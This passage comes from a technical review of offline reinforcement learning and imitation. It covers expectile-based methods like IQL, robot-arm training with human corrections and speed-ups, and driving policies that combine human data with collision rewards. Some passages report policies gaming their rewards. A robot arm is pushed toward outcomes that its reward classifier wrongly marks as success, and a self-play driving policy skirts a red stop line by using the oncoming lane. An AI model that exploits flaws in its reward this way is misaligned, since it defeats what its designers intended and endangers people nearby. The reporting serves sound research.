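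Further training in the simulator made a larger difference. On versions of the pen, door and ball tasks, a million steps of it raised the offline policies' combined score from 38.1 to 124.0. The score for moving the ball rose from 0 to 31.0. The recorded data alone were apparently not enough for these tasks, whichever value of τ the designers chose.

### Drops at high τ

*Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Kang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports that IQL's locomotion total fell by 16.2% when a high τ replaced the official setting. Several other changes were about as harmful. For example, removing IQL's usual reward rescaling lowered the total by 17.2%. Multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies the advantages by the same constant, which affects the weights in the same way as changing the temperature β, so a badly chosen β may partly explain this drop.

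The total also fell by 16.3% when the team trained the policy after the value networks had finished instead of alongside them. In theory the order should not matter, because the policy does not influence the values. Kang and colleagues tuned two older methods, CQL and Critic Regularized Regression, until both had higher locomotion totals than IQL. Small differences between methods on this benchmark may therefore be due more to tuning than to expectiles.

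Experiments with a safety filter suggest one reason why a high τ can do harm. A safety filter changes another policy's actions only as much as necessary to keep the system out of danger. In *V-OCBF*, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) train a network to score how safe each situation is, using an expectile loss on the scores of the situations that followed in the records. With a high τ, a situation's score is based on the safest recorded way to continue from it. The table shows results for three simulated robots that had to keep below a speed limit. The cost, which counts violations of the limit, was zero for all three at every τ up to 0.9.

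| Robot | Reward at τ = 0.5 | at 0.7 | at 0.9 | at 0.99 | Cost at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 565 | 640 | 792 | 735 | 0.02 |
| Half Cheetah | 100 | 181 | 680 | 583 | 0.05 |
| Hopper | 97 | 127 | 770 | 527 | 0.27 |

Raising τ from 0.9 to 0.99 made all three robots slower to earn reward and less safe. The V-OCBF paper attributes this to rare lucky outcomes, which are treated as normal when τ is very high. Its method is especially exposed to luck because it uses a single network and applies the expectile directly to what happened next. IQL avoids this design by using a separate value function.

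In a simulated vehicle that moves deterministically, the same filter kept improving as τ rose to 0.99, with the share of safe episodes increasing from 96.5% at τ = 0.5 to 98.3% at τ = 0.99. Most of the benefit came from having a filter at all, since the cloned driving policy without one was safe in only 48.9% of episodes.

### Adapting τ to the data

A single τ has to serve both situations with plenty of recorded actions and situations with hardly any. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, adapts it to each situation. The method trains several value networks and measures how much they disagree. It divides the disagreement by a typical prediction error on held-out data to obtain an uncertainty score u, and sets

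τ(s) = τ_min + (τ_max − τ_min) / (1 + exp(c(u − 1))),

where c controls how sharply τ changes. With a range from 0.5 to 0.9, a situation with u = 1 gets a τ of 0.7. Where the networks agree τ is higher, and where they disagree it is lower.

UNIQ averaged 85.2 over the nine locomotion data sets, compared with a published average of 81.6 for IQL, and scored higher on each one. There are reasons to treat this result cautiously. The held-out data provide a statistical guarantee about prediction errors overall, but Upadhyay says it does not hold for each situation. The method also subtracts from the values a separate penalty for disagreement, whose strength depends on the task. A strength of 1.0 gave a score of 77.4 on one walking task but only 13.7 on a hopping task.

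On that hopping task, UNIQ averages 101.6 over three training runs in the main results, but a later comparison lists 59.3 for the first run alone. If both figures measured the same thing, the other two runs would have to average about 123, higher than any score in the paper's main comparison.

It is also unclear how much the adaptive τ contributes. In UNIQ, the Q-values do not depend on τ(s), because their targets use value networks with a fixed τ of 0.7. The adaptive network supplies only the V in the policy weights, and this V cancels when the policy compares actions in the same situation. In an exact version of the method, τ(s) could therefore change how much the policy network learns from each situation, but it could change which actions the policy prefers only by changing which weights reach the clipping limit. Fixing τ at 0.9 lowered the scores in one test, but the test had only one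 run per task, which is too few to settle the question.

### Errors in policy extraction

Good value estimates are of little use if the policy takes actions they do not cover. *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture of Gaussians instead of a single-peaked distribution, so the policy can represent a left turn and a right turn separately.

When it acts, GEM generates many candidate actions and picks the one with the highest score. As in best-of-N sampling, generating more candidates raises the chance that at least one is badly overrated. To counter this, the score is the average of several Q estimates, minus a multiple of their disagreement, plus a bonus for actions to which a separate clone of the demonstrator assigns high probability. The bonus discourages unusual actions without forbidding them. It depends on how an action compares with the other candidates in the same situation,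 so it has a similar effect whether the demonstrator's behaviour there was varied or uniform.

In *EpiFlow*, Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026) measured how much the extraction method can matter. They learned values for a simulated boat that must avoid obstacles in a river, then derived policies from those values in three ways.

| Extraction method | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted cloning | −716.6 | 18.56 |
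| Diffusion model | −584.5 | 0 |
| Flow matching | −496.2 | 0 |

Diffusion models and flow matching both turn random noise into actions step by step, and can represent several separate choices. EpiFlow attributes the poor result of weighted cloning to its inability to represent such choices. But the flow-matching policy was also trained to maximise the Q-value directly, with a penalty for moving away from a model of the recorded behaviour, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how the policy represents actions.

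Another response is to let the value estimates extend a little beyond the recorded actions, since the deployed policy will go there anyway. Yang and colleagues add small random changes to the actions of the current policy and mix the resulting Q-values into IQL's targets with a weight λ. If the two kinds of estimate never differ by more than e, the final Q-values differ from those of pure IQL by at most

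γλe/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, λ = 0.1 and e = 1, this comes to 9.9, so a small local error can grow about tenfold even when it makes up only a tenth of the target.

### Expectiles in safety-constrained learning

EpiFlow is designed to maximise reward while keeping the boat out of the obstacles. It learns whether a policy starting from each situation could earn at least a given total reward without ever entering a forbidden area. When acting, it searches for the highest total that seems achievable and chooses actions that suit this target. Like IQL, it uses an expectile of the recorded actions' values in place of the maximum over all actions.

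Here, raising τ made the boat safer. The share of safe episodes was 88.9% at τ = 0.5, 98.9% at 0.7, 99.9% at 0.8 and 100% at 0.9, while the average reward fell only from −485.9 to −496.1. At τ = 0.5, the method's estimates are based on the boat continuing to steer at random, as it did in the data. At a higher τ, they reflect that better actions would keep the boat safe.

This works because the designers defined a function that identifies dangerous situations. The expectile helps predict whether the boat can avoid them, but it cannot add a danger that the function leaves out. The method also assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. EpiFlow acknowledges that, if chance affects the result, its data cannot reveal the worst outcome of an action, because they record only one outcome for each step.

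*GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses expectiles for tasks in which a user asks for a certain reward and sets a limit on the cost. Users often ask for impossible combinations, so GAS estimates the highest reward that the data show to be achievable within the cost limit, and trains the policy to aim for that instead. It uses an expectile rather than the maximum because a few lucky steps with high reward and low cost would otherwise make the target unrealistic. Liu and colleagues report better safety than existing methods under tight cost limits, and a 6% improvement in performance under loose ones.

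An expectile only partly solves the problem of luck in GAS, because GAS applies it to the total rewards that followed each recorded step, which reflect luck as well as good decisions. For the gamble with an average value of 2, the maximum would set a target of 20, and the 0.9 expectile would still set a target of 10.

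## Robot arms: exceeding human operators in success and speed

Implicit Q-learning gained little over cloning when its data came from people. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a larger comparison from the same year, used teleoperation data, recorded by people steering robot arms remotely, and found that other offline methods did much worse than cloning. Robots that could practise have since done far better than cloned policies.

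### Offline learning from teleoperation

The study, usually called robomimic after its software, compared six learning methods. For each simulated task, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations. For most tasks, six operators of varying skill also recorded 50 each. The two easiest tasks had a third data set from a reinforcement learning agent at many stages of its training. The only reward was for completing the task.

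The table gives success rates in percent. Cloning with memory uses a network that takes recent history into account. Batch-Constrained Q-Learning (BCQ) chooses among actions that resemble the recorded ones, and CQL lowers the values of unfamiliar actions.

| Task and source of data | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube, agent | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 64.0 |
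| Moving a can, agent | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
| Moving a can, six operators | 86.0 | 100 | 62.7 | 22.0 |
| Putting a nut on a peg, one operator | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Putting a nut on a peg, six operators | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
| Passing a hammer between two arms, six operators | 11.3 | 65.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

BCQ did best of these four methods on the agent's data but did worse than both kinds of cloning on the human data. The figures are too high for every method, because Mandlekar's team tested each policy throughout training and reported its best result.

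One likely reason is that the human data are narrow. The agent's data mix poor attempts with expert ones, so a value function can learn which actions lead to failure. The operators generally completed the task, and the weaker ones mainly took longer. According to *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), which uses the six operators' data as a benchmark, 900 of these demonstrations contain 174,614 steps, or about 194 each. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value at the start is 0.1423 for success after 194 steps and 0.1409 for success after 195. A value network would have to be accurate to about 0.001 to detect an action that wastes one step.

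But narrow data can't be the whole explanation. In another test, one operator moved the can from each of 100 starting positions twice, once into the bin and once deliberately outside it. A perfect clone would put the can outside the bin half the time, while a value function should easily distinguish the two outcomes. Plain cloning succeeded 64.0% of the time, BCQ 44.7% and CQL 6.0%. IRIS, which combines memory with learned values, did best at 75.3%. People's actions depend partly on what they did a moment earlier, which may cause errors in a value function based only on the present situation. But plain cloning also had no memory, and it outperformed BCQ.

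### Practice with human corrections

Practice gives a robot data on its own failures and on what happens when it tries something new. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained real robot arms this way using their system, HIL-SERL, which they describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*.

An operator first collects about 200 examples of the task finished and 1,000 of it unfinished. These are used to train a classifier on camera images, and the robot gets a reward only when the classifier classifies the task as complete. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts to practise. When it gets stuck or heads for a state it cannot recover from, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse, corrects it and hands back control.

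The learner keeps one store of demonstrations and corrections, and another of everything that happens during practice, including the corrections. Each training batch draws half its data from each store, so early human actions keep a large influence even after hours of practice. The policy learns to choose actions with high Q-values, with no penalty for departing from what the operator did.

The table compares HIL-SERL with clones, which learned by imitating demonstrations and corrections. For most tasks, the clones had the same number of each as HIL-SERL, but the clone for flipping an object had 200 demonstrations and no corrections.

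| Task | Clone's success | HIL-SERL's success | Clone's time | HIL-SERL's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Clipping in a cable | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |
| Average over all tasks | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |

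Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6. Each result in the five task rows comes from 100 trials. Even with 100 successes in 100 trials, the true failure rate could be up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

The robot learns to work faster without being told to, because the discount factor makes an early success worth more than a late one. If a robot acts ten times a second and the discount factor is 0.99, success after 9.6 seconds is worth 0.38 and success after 5.4 seconds is worth 0.58. A policy cloned from the operator's demonstrations has no such incentive, so it keeps the operator's pauses. Luo and colleagues call their cycle times superhuman, but they compare them with the clones' times. This is weaker evidence than beating the teleoperator would be, especially when the clone fails half the time.

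They also tested what the human input contributes:

| Method | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning that pulls the policy towards 200 demonstrations (DAPG) | 8% | 18% | 72% |
| HIL-SERL without demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HIL-SERL with 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
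| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DAPG is the only method here that explicitly limits departure from the demonstrations, and it did no better than the clone on the two precise tasks. Luo and colleagues find this unsurprising, since a policy that must stay near the demonstrations inherits their weaknesses. Corrections, by contrast, showed the robot what to do in situations its own mistakes had led to, and left it free to find something better.

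Some of the resulting behaviour looks like skill the robot acquired through practice. When the two arms jammed while fitting the dashboard, they lifted quickly, broke contact and tried again. When someone forced a gripper open mid-task, the robot picked the part up again. During training, the operator's attention and a low-level controller that restricts the arm's movements guarded against undesirable new behaviour. By the end of training, the operator no longer needed to intervene. Luo and colleagues did not test the finished policies in unstructured surroundings.

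The reward classifier is another weak point. It is generally more than 95% accurate, but it sometimes mistakes an unfinished task for a finished one. Because the policy is rewarded for these mistakes, training can push it toward them. The team collected extra examples of such errors when necessary.

### RECAP and the advantage label

HIL-SERL trains a small network for each task. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, applied similar ideas to a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method, called RECAP. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then practises a particular task, sometimes with an operator who steps in to correct it.

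The reward is −1 for every step until the task is done, with a large extra penalty for failure. A value network learns to predict this total, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining. Suppose it predicts 400 steps to go, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The robot has used 50 steps to make 70 steps' worth of progress, so the advantage of those actions is 20.

Each action in the training data carries the label "Advantage: positive" if its advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The model learns to imitate every action given its label. At deployment, it always receives the positive label. Unlike advantage-weighted cloning, this method makes full use of poor actions, because the model learns them as examples of the negative label.

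The label also limits how far the policy can move. By Bayes' rule,

π(a | positive) = π(a) × P(positive | a) / P(positive),

where π is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. P(positive | a) is at most 1, so no action's density ratio can exceed 1/P(positive). If 40% of the actions in some situation have the positive label, the cap is 2.5, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.4. An exact model would obey this cap at every decision, though the ratios would still multiply over an episode. Each round of practice also adds the robot's own behaviour to the mixture, so over several rounds the cap allows larger departures from the original demonstrators. Amin and colleagues restart each round from the pre-trained model because they found this useful for avoiding drift. They also mention that stronger forms of conditioning can push actions to the edge of the support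 and make the robot aggressive.

Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value network predicts. This is reasonable if the corrections are always good, but Amin and colleagues point out that taking over a moving robot is disruptive and even experts do it inconsistently. Their method relies on corrections to fix large mistakes and on the robot's own practice to improve subtler things such as speed.

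On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled throughput (successes per hour) and cut the failure rate by more than half, compared with an earlier stage of the same model that had learned each task from demonstrations alone. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight. If the earlier model was already fairly reliable, most of the throughput gain must have come from speed. For example, raising success from 80% to 90% would increase throughput by only 12.5%, so each attempt would also have to be about 1.8 times faster to double it. One aim was to exceed the speed of human teleoperation, but these gains are not measured against human operators.

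### Running a clone faster

Engineers can measure exactly how far a robot departs from its demonstrator in speed by comparing how long each takes to make the same movement. Speed is also an obvious thing to improve, because teleoperation is slow. *SPEEDTUNING* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of putting a velcro shoe on a foot, which takes more than 22 seconds by teleoperation and less than 5 by hand. A robot 2.4 times faster than its teleoperator would still need about 9 seconds.

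The simplest way to speed up a cloned policy is to play its predicted movements faster. *SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this fails because the arm lags behind its targets and ends up in positions that the demonstrations do not cover, where the policy's next predictions are worse. Computation time also limits the speed-up, because a policy usually predicts a series of actions at once and the robot must not run out of them before the next series arrives. If computing the next series takes 0.3 seconds and the robot has 12 actions left to execute in the meantime, each action must last at least 0.025 seconds. If each action lasted 0.1 seconds in the demonstrations, the maximum speed-up is therefore 4.

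SAIL trains the policy on the positions the arm reached instead of those the operator commanded, and follows them with a more accurate controller. It also slows down for complex movements and whenever the gripper opens or closes. Arachchige and colleagues report speeds of up to 4 times the demonstration speed in simulation and 3.2 times on real robots.

Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured how much less often a cloned policy succeeds when it runs faster. They trained policies for four tasks on a real robot, including stacking a cube and pouring almonds, and commanded them to run at different speeds. To speed up a policy, the standard method merges several predicted movements into one larger movement. Their method, *FreeSpeed*, merges movements more cautiously when they change direction.

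| Commanded speed | Standard method: success | Standard method: actual speed | FreeSpeed: success | FreeSpeed: actual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 93.8% | 1.00× | same policy | same policy |
| 2× | 77.5% | 1.69× | 97.5% | 1.44× |
| 3× | 38.8% | 1.93× | 95.0% | 1.62× |
| 4× | 11.2% | 2.18× | 91.2% | 1.75× |

The robot never came close to three or four times its normal speed, so the standard method's success rate collapsed at around twice normal speed. At a command of 4×, the standard method succeeded only at pouring almonds. Comparing the methods at the same command overstates FreeSpeed's advantage, because FreeSpeed ran more slowly at every command. The fairest comparison is between FreeSpeed at a command of 4×, which ran at 1.75× and succeeded 91.2% of the time, and the standard method at a command of 2×, which ran at 1.69× and succeeded 77.5% of the time.

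FreeSpeed measures a change of direction as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between one movement and the next, which is 0 on a straight line and 1 at a right angle. It takes the largest value I in the predicted series and multiplies the length of each movement by

f_c + (f_s − f_c) exp(−λI),

where f_s is the factor for straight lines, f_c is the cautious factor for sharp turns, and λ sets how quickly one gives way to the other. With f_s = 2, f_c = 1 and λ = 3, the factor is 2 on a straight line, 1.67 for a 30-degree turn and 1.05 for a right angle.

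This works because operators tend to hesitate and make small adjustments when they grasp or place objects, and the clone reproduces the hesitation. In one simulated task at a commanded speed of 2×, Hu's team measured how far the robot's observations were from the training data. The median distance was 1.79 times its normal value with the standard method and 1.09 times with FreeSpeed.

Slowing the robot down can also reduce its success rate. When Hu and colleagues commanded the same real robot to run at a fifth of its normal speed, success fell to 55.0% with the simple method, while FreeSpeed kept it at 90.0%. A slower arm produces observations that the clone has not learned to handle, even though the arm has more time to stop.

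### Timing from faster demonstrators

Another approach is to imitate only the fastest demonstrations. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on the fastest 16,609 of 74,546 recorded episodes. These episodes were 1.5 times as fast as the full set, but in simulation the policy was only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on all the episodes. Some episodes may have been fast because their tasks were easy, and these would teach the policy little about doing other tasks quickly.

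Moon's team had more success by separating the path from the timing. They trained a model to predict how fast various demonstrators would move along each part of a path, given its shape, the camera images and the instruction. They kept the path of every demonstration, replaced its timing with that of the faster demonstrators, and trained the policy on the result. Some of the fast demonstrations came from people holding the gripper by hand, without a robot arm.

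The table shows how policies performed on a real robot. Each result comes from 30 attempts, and the times are averages over successful attempts only. The retimed policy ran at the 95th percentile of predicted speed.

| Policy | Stacking cups: success | Time | Folding a towel: success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original timing, all episodes | 97% | 6.02 s | 97% | 5.52 s |
| Original timing, fastest quarter | 30% | 7.14 s | 60% | 5.41 s |
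| Retimed, all episodes | 97% | 3.50 s | 97% | 4.20 s |

On the cup task, the policy trained on the fastest quarter of the demonstrations (98 of 412) was slower and less reliable than the one trained on all of them. Selecting whole episodes discarded the paths in the other demonstrations, whereas retiming could use them all.

Retiming also casts doubt on the way FreeSpeed and SAIL determine where to slow the arm. Both slow it around grasps, but when Moon and colleagues gave teleoperated paths the timing of handheld demonstrations, the arm sped up more near grasps and releases (1.57 times) than in between (1.28 times). Some of the hesitation near a grasp therefore comes from the awkwardness of remote control rather than from the task, and we can't tell from a clone's movements alone which kind it has copied.

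The predicted timing itself limits the policy's speed, since the policy learns only speeds that some demonstrator has shown. A human pace can still be too fast for a robot, so a controller slows the arm wherever it would exceed its limits on velocity, acceleration or torque. With an ordinary controller instead, the policy trained on the original timing folded the towel in only 4 of 30 attempts.

### Keeping the path and rewarding speed

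In SpeedTuning, a reward chooses the timing. Yuan and colleagues first train a clone and then leave it unchanged. A second policy watches the same scene and picks a speed from a short list, and reinforcement learning trains it to maximise

α × v^β + task reward,

added up over the steps, where v is the chosen speed and the task reward is 1 for success. The exponent β matters because a faster robot collects the speed reward for fewer steps. A movement that takes 500 steps at normal speed takes 250 at double speed. If β is 1 and there is no discounting, both earn 500α in total, so there is nothing to gain from hurrying. If β is 2, the faster run earns 1,000α and the normal one 500α.

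The weight α then sets the trade-off between success and speed. With β = 2, running at 4× earns 2,000α, which is 1,000α more than at 2×. If α is 0.0001, the difference is 0.1, so running at 4× gives a higher expected reward as long as it lowers the success rate by less than ten percentage points (assuming that failed attempts run just as long).

On real robots, the learned speed varied with the stage of the task. When disposing of a tea bag, the robot ran at 2× while it grasped the tag, which swings on its string, and at 4× when it threw the bag away. It completed an almond-pouring task in 200 steps instead of 500, slowing down while it poured. The success rate was slightly lower than the cloned policy's at normal speed. Yuan and colleagues think this may be because they stopped training before it converged.

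Keeping the arm on the clone's path limits what a faulty reward can do. The arm can't learn to take a shortcut over somebody's hand or throw a cup it should carry, because the clone proposes every movement and the reward only affects the speed. If the operators steered around a fixed obstacle, the robot does too, provided the arm follows its targets accurately. The protection is weaker over a whole task, because the clone receives a new observation after each stretch of movement and may propose a different path if the faster arm has ended up somewhere unusual. FreeSpeed changes the lengths of the movements, so it doesn't strictly keep to the path even within a stretch.

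This limit does not bound the density ratio between the new policy and the demonstrator. If no operator ever moved at double speed, the demonstrator's probability of doing so is zero, and the new policy is outside the demonstrator's support. Its behaviour matches the demonstrations only if timing is ignored.

Speed matters most where the robot touches something. Doubling the speed along the same path quadruples the accelerations, the kinetic energy, and the distance needed to stop with the same braking force. In Moon and colleagues' simulations, running the original policy 2.48 times faster raised the hand's average peak speed from 0.30 to 0.69 metres per second, or about 5.3 times the kinetic energy. Their retimed policy was almost as fast overall, at 2.38 times the original speed, but the hand's average peak speed was only 0.52 metres per second, or about 3 times the original kinetic energy.

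A reward for finishing quickly penalizes this energy only if it causes a failure. HIL-SERL's reward discourages pressing a memory card slightly too hard, because that tilts the card in the gripper and spoils the insertion, but it would not penalize a force that weakens the card without tilting it. Limiting the robot's torque does not solve this problem, because an arm can break a delicate part while staying well within its torque limits.

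For tasks with contact, Luo and colleagues used a controller that acts like a spring between the arm and its target position, and they limited how far the target could be from the arm. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a maximum distance of one centimetre, such a spring pushes with at most 10 newtons, whatever the policy outputs. The force can briefly exceed that limit in a fast collision because of the arm's momentum.

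## Driving: adding a safety reward to recorded human driving

Recorded driving contains few crashes, so a cloned driver has little to copy in the moments before one. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) cites an average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km in the United States, and as many as one per 24,800 km in San Francisco. A dataset of 100,000 miles would therefore contain about 0.2 crashes at the US average and 6.5 at the San Francisco rate. Near-crashes are more common, but ordinary driving still makes up nearly all of the data. A reward that penalises collisions can train the policy to avoid them in situations where the recordings offer little to copy. The designers of the robot arms let their policies depart from the demonstrators mainly for speed and reliability, whereas here the departure is meant to make the policy safer.

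### Imitation plus a collision penalty

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested this at the self-driving company Waymo, with over 100,000 miles of human driving from San Francisco cut into ten-second segments. Their policy π maximises

expected total reward + λ × average of ln π(a|s) over the recorded actions.

The second term is behavioural cloning, and λ sets its weight. The first term uses an actor-critic method, in which one network (the critic) learns Q-values and another (the actor, or policy) shifts towards actions with high Q-values. The policy drives in a simulator during training.

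The reward contains only two penalties. If the nearest vehicle is d metres away, the collision part is

min(d − 1, 0),

so passing another car at 0.4 metres costs 0.6 at every step. The other penalty starts one metre inside the edge of the road and reaches its maximum of 2 one metre beyond it. A car that stands still in a clear space gets a perfect score of zero, and only the imitation term gives it a reason to drive anywhere.

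The reward also gives little weight to events more than a few seconds away. The discount factor was 0.92, so if the policy acts 15 times a second, theolds rate at which the recordings were sampled, a collision two seconds ahead counts for only 8% as much as an immediate one. The policy therefore has to learn longer-range habits, such as keeping to a lane, mostly from the recorded human driving. In situations that nobody recorded, the imitation term has no direct effect, and the reward guides the policy instead.

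To find hard cases, Lu's team trained a classifier to predict which segments would end in a collision or near miss when one of Waymo's planners drove them in simulation, so "hard" means hard for that planner. The table gives the percentage of test segments in which the car hit something or left the road, for policies trained on the hardest 10% of the data. Adversarial imitation lets the policy drive in the simulator and trains it to end up in the same situations as human drivers.

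| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All segments | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 3.64 | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.45 | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.33 | 4.11 | 5.60 | 71% |
| Cloning plus reward | 2.59 | 2.01 | 2.81 | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of segments, the combination failed 38% less often than adversarial imitation and 55% less often than cloning, but over all segments, adversarial imitation did slightly better than the combination.

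Policies trained on the whole data set show more clearly where reward and imitation each help. Training on reward alone led to fewer failures than cloning on the hardest 1% of segments (5.29% against 9.74%), but more over all segments (6.66% against 4.35%).

### Why the weighted sum worked

Carey's worst-case objection to weighted sums, that they put no cap on the density ratio, also applies to this objective. The missing cap did little damage because the reward closely matched what the test measured. Both penalise collisions and leaving the road. The simulator provides exact distances, and training in it puts no one at risk.

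Progress, which the reward left out, fell to 88% of the human distance, a mild case of the hidden loss in Carey's analysis. Lu and colleagues found that adding a small reward for progress recovered much of it without making the driving much less safe. They also classified 40 failures each from the combination and from adversarial imitation. Fewer of the combination's failures involved clipping objects (8 against 16) or leaving the road (2 against 8). But the reward has no term for lanes, and 7 of the combination's failures involved moving into a lane where it should not have been, against none for adversarial imitation.

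Another 15 of the combination's failures were collisions in which other vehicles, replaying their recorded movements, drove into the car because it was no longer where the human had been. Adversarial imitation had 6 such failures. Some of these collisions are artefacts of the replay, since a real driver might have braked. But a car that does something other drivers don't expect is also a hazard on a real road.

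### Conventions and the game of Diplomacy

The need to follow local conventions is a second reason to stay near human behaviour, and it applies even if the reward is perfect. Suppose two cars meet in a narrow street and each can swerve left or right. They never crash if both always swerve to their own left, or both always to their own right. A policy trained by self-play (driving among copies of itself) may settle on either rule, and half of the time it will be the wrong one for the country it is in.

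Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, but they worked on games. One was Diplomacy, in which seven players move at the same time and need each other's cooperation. (They used the version in which players cannot talk.) In each turn, a clone of human players proposes up to 30 likely actions for every player, and a value network trained on human games estimates the outcome of each combination. The program then simulates many rounds in which every player adjusts its policy π to maximise

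expected value − λ × KL(π‖h),

where h is the clone, which they call the anchor policy. The average policy over the rounds decides the move.

With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human moves as accurately as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of the clone. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than the same search with no penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better. The search without a penalty also chose only among moves to which the clone assigned high probability, so that restriction alone was not enough to make it play like a person.

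A small penalty can improve the score because, when two conventions earn the same reward, the penalty alone determines which one the policy favors, however small λ is. But it is a much weaker limit on how far the policy can move from the clone. Jacob and colleagues prove that the policy's final KL divergence from the clone is at most the largest possible reward divided by λ. If the largest reward is 1, that bound is 10 nats at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at λ = 0.001.

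### Self-play with a human anchor

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied the idea to driving. They cloned 30 minutes of recorded driving, then trained a policy by self-play in 200 traffic scenes of nine seconds each. A car earned a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and 0 otherwise, and the simulator removed it if it crashed or left the road. The training loss weighted the KL penalty at 6% and the reinforcement learning objective at 94%.

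For the test, they put the policy in control of one car in new scenes while the other cars replayed human recordings.

| Policy | Collided | Left the road | Reached the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 14.4% | 19.1% | 44.0% |
| Self-play | 27.3% | 7.0% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with the human anchor | 14.7% | 9.3% | 76.3% |

The policy without an anchor collided only 8.9% of the time when the other cars in these scenes were copies of itself, so most of its collisions with replayed humans happened because it relied on other cars driving as it did. The anchor also cut the average distance from the human's path by 59% in the training scenes. Slightly more cars left the road with the anchor, because the clone drives off the road quite often and the policy copies some of its mistakes.

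Realism and safety were therefore compatible up to a point, but the anchored policy collided at least as often as the clone. A version trained only against replayed human drivers collided less often (11.4%) but also reached its destination less often (72.7%).

The penalty in this work runs in the opposite direction from the one in Diplomacy. It averages over the clone's actions instead of the new policy's:

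Σ h(a) ln(h(a)/π(a)).

The cost is high if the policy gives up something people often do, and surprisingly low if it adds something they almost never do. Suppose the clone takes a disastrous action once in a million times. One nat of the usual KL divergence lets the new policy take it 9.5% of the time, but one nat in this direction allows

1 − e⁻¹ = 63%.

The penalty for departing from the clone is finite even for an action that the clone never takes. The cloning term of Lu and colleagues has the same property. Such a penalty works well for teaching conventions, which are by definition common, but it is poor at preventing rare harms, so the penalty for crashing has to prevent them. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the departure penalty mattered little in their games, but they were measuring strength and resemblance to people, not rare disasters.

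### Self-play without human driving

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, at Apple, used no human driving data. In their simulator, Gigaflow, one network drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. The network controls every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, but each has its own random reward weights. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. When the network controls one road user, it cannot see the others' weights, so it has to learn to cope with a range of behavior without knowing in advance how each of them will act.

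The resulting policy beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks that it had not trained on. On one, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes based on real recordings, and the team judged that it could have avoided only five of those collisions.

The reward still encoded human conventions, with terms for staying centred in the lane, driving in its direction, stopping at red lights and stop signs, and avoiding harsh acceleration. A map with lane directions showed the policy which side of the road to use. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) count nine individually tuned reward terms and call this approach brittle and labour-intensive.

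An attempt to follow Gigaflow in a real city supports that criticism. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu in Estonia. In one standard test, their better policy at avoiding collisions got a driving score of 29, against 93 for Gigaflow. Their networks were a tenth of the size and had far less practice, so scale may explain part of the difference. Other failures came from the reward:

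- The simulator penalised crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. The policy learned to drive around it in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected.
- At junctions where a side road had a stop line, the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one of 63 scenes.
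- When a pedestrian was already on a crosswalk, the policy drove across in front of them in 15% of cases and behind them in 71%. It stopped in the rest.

The team could close the red-light loophole with another penalty, but they have not found a general rule for deciding whether a driver gave way properly. They suggest learning giving way and similar behaviour from human data.

### Thirty minutes of human data

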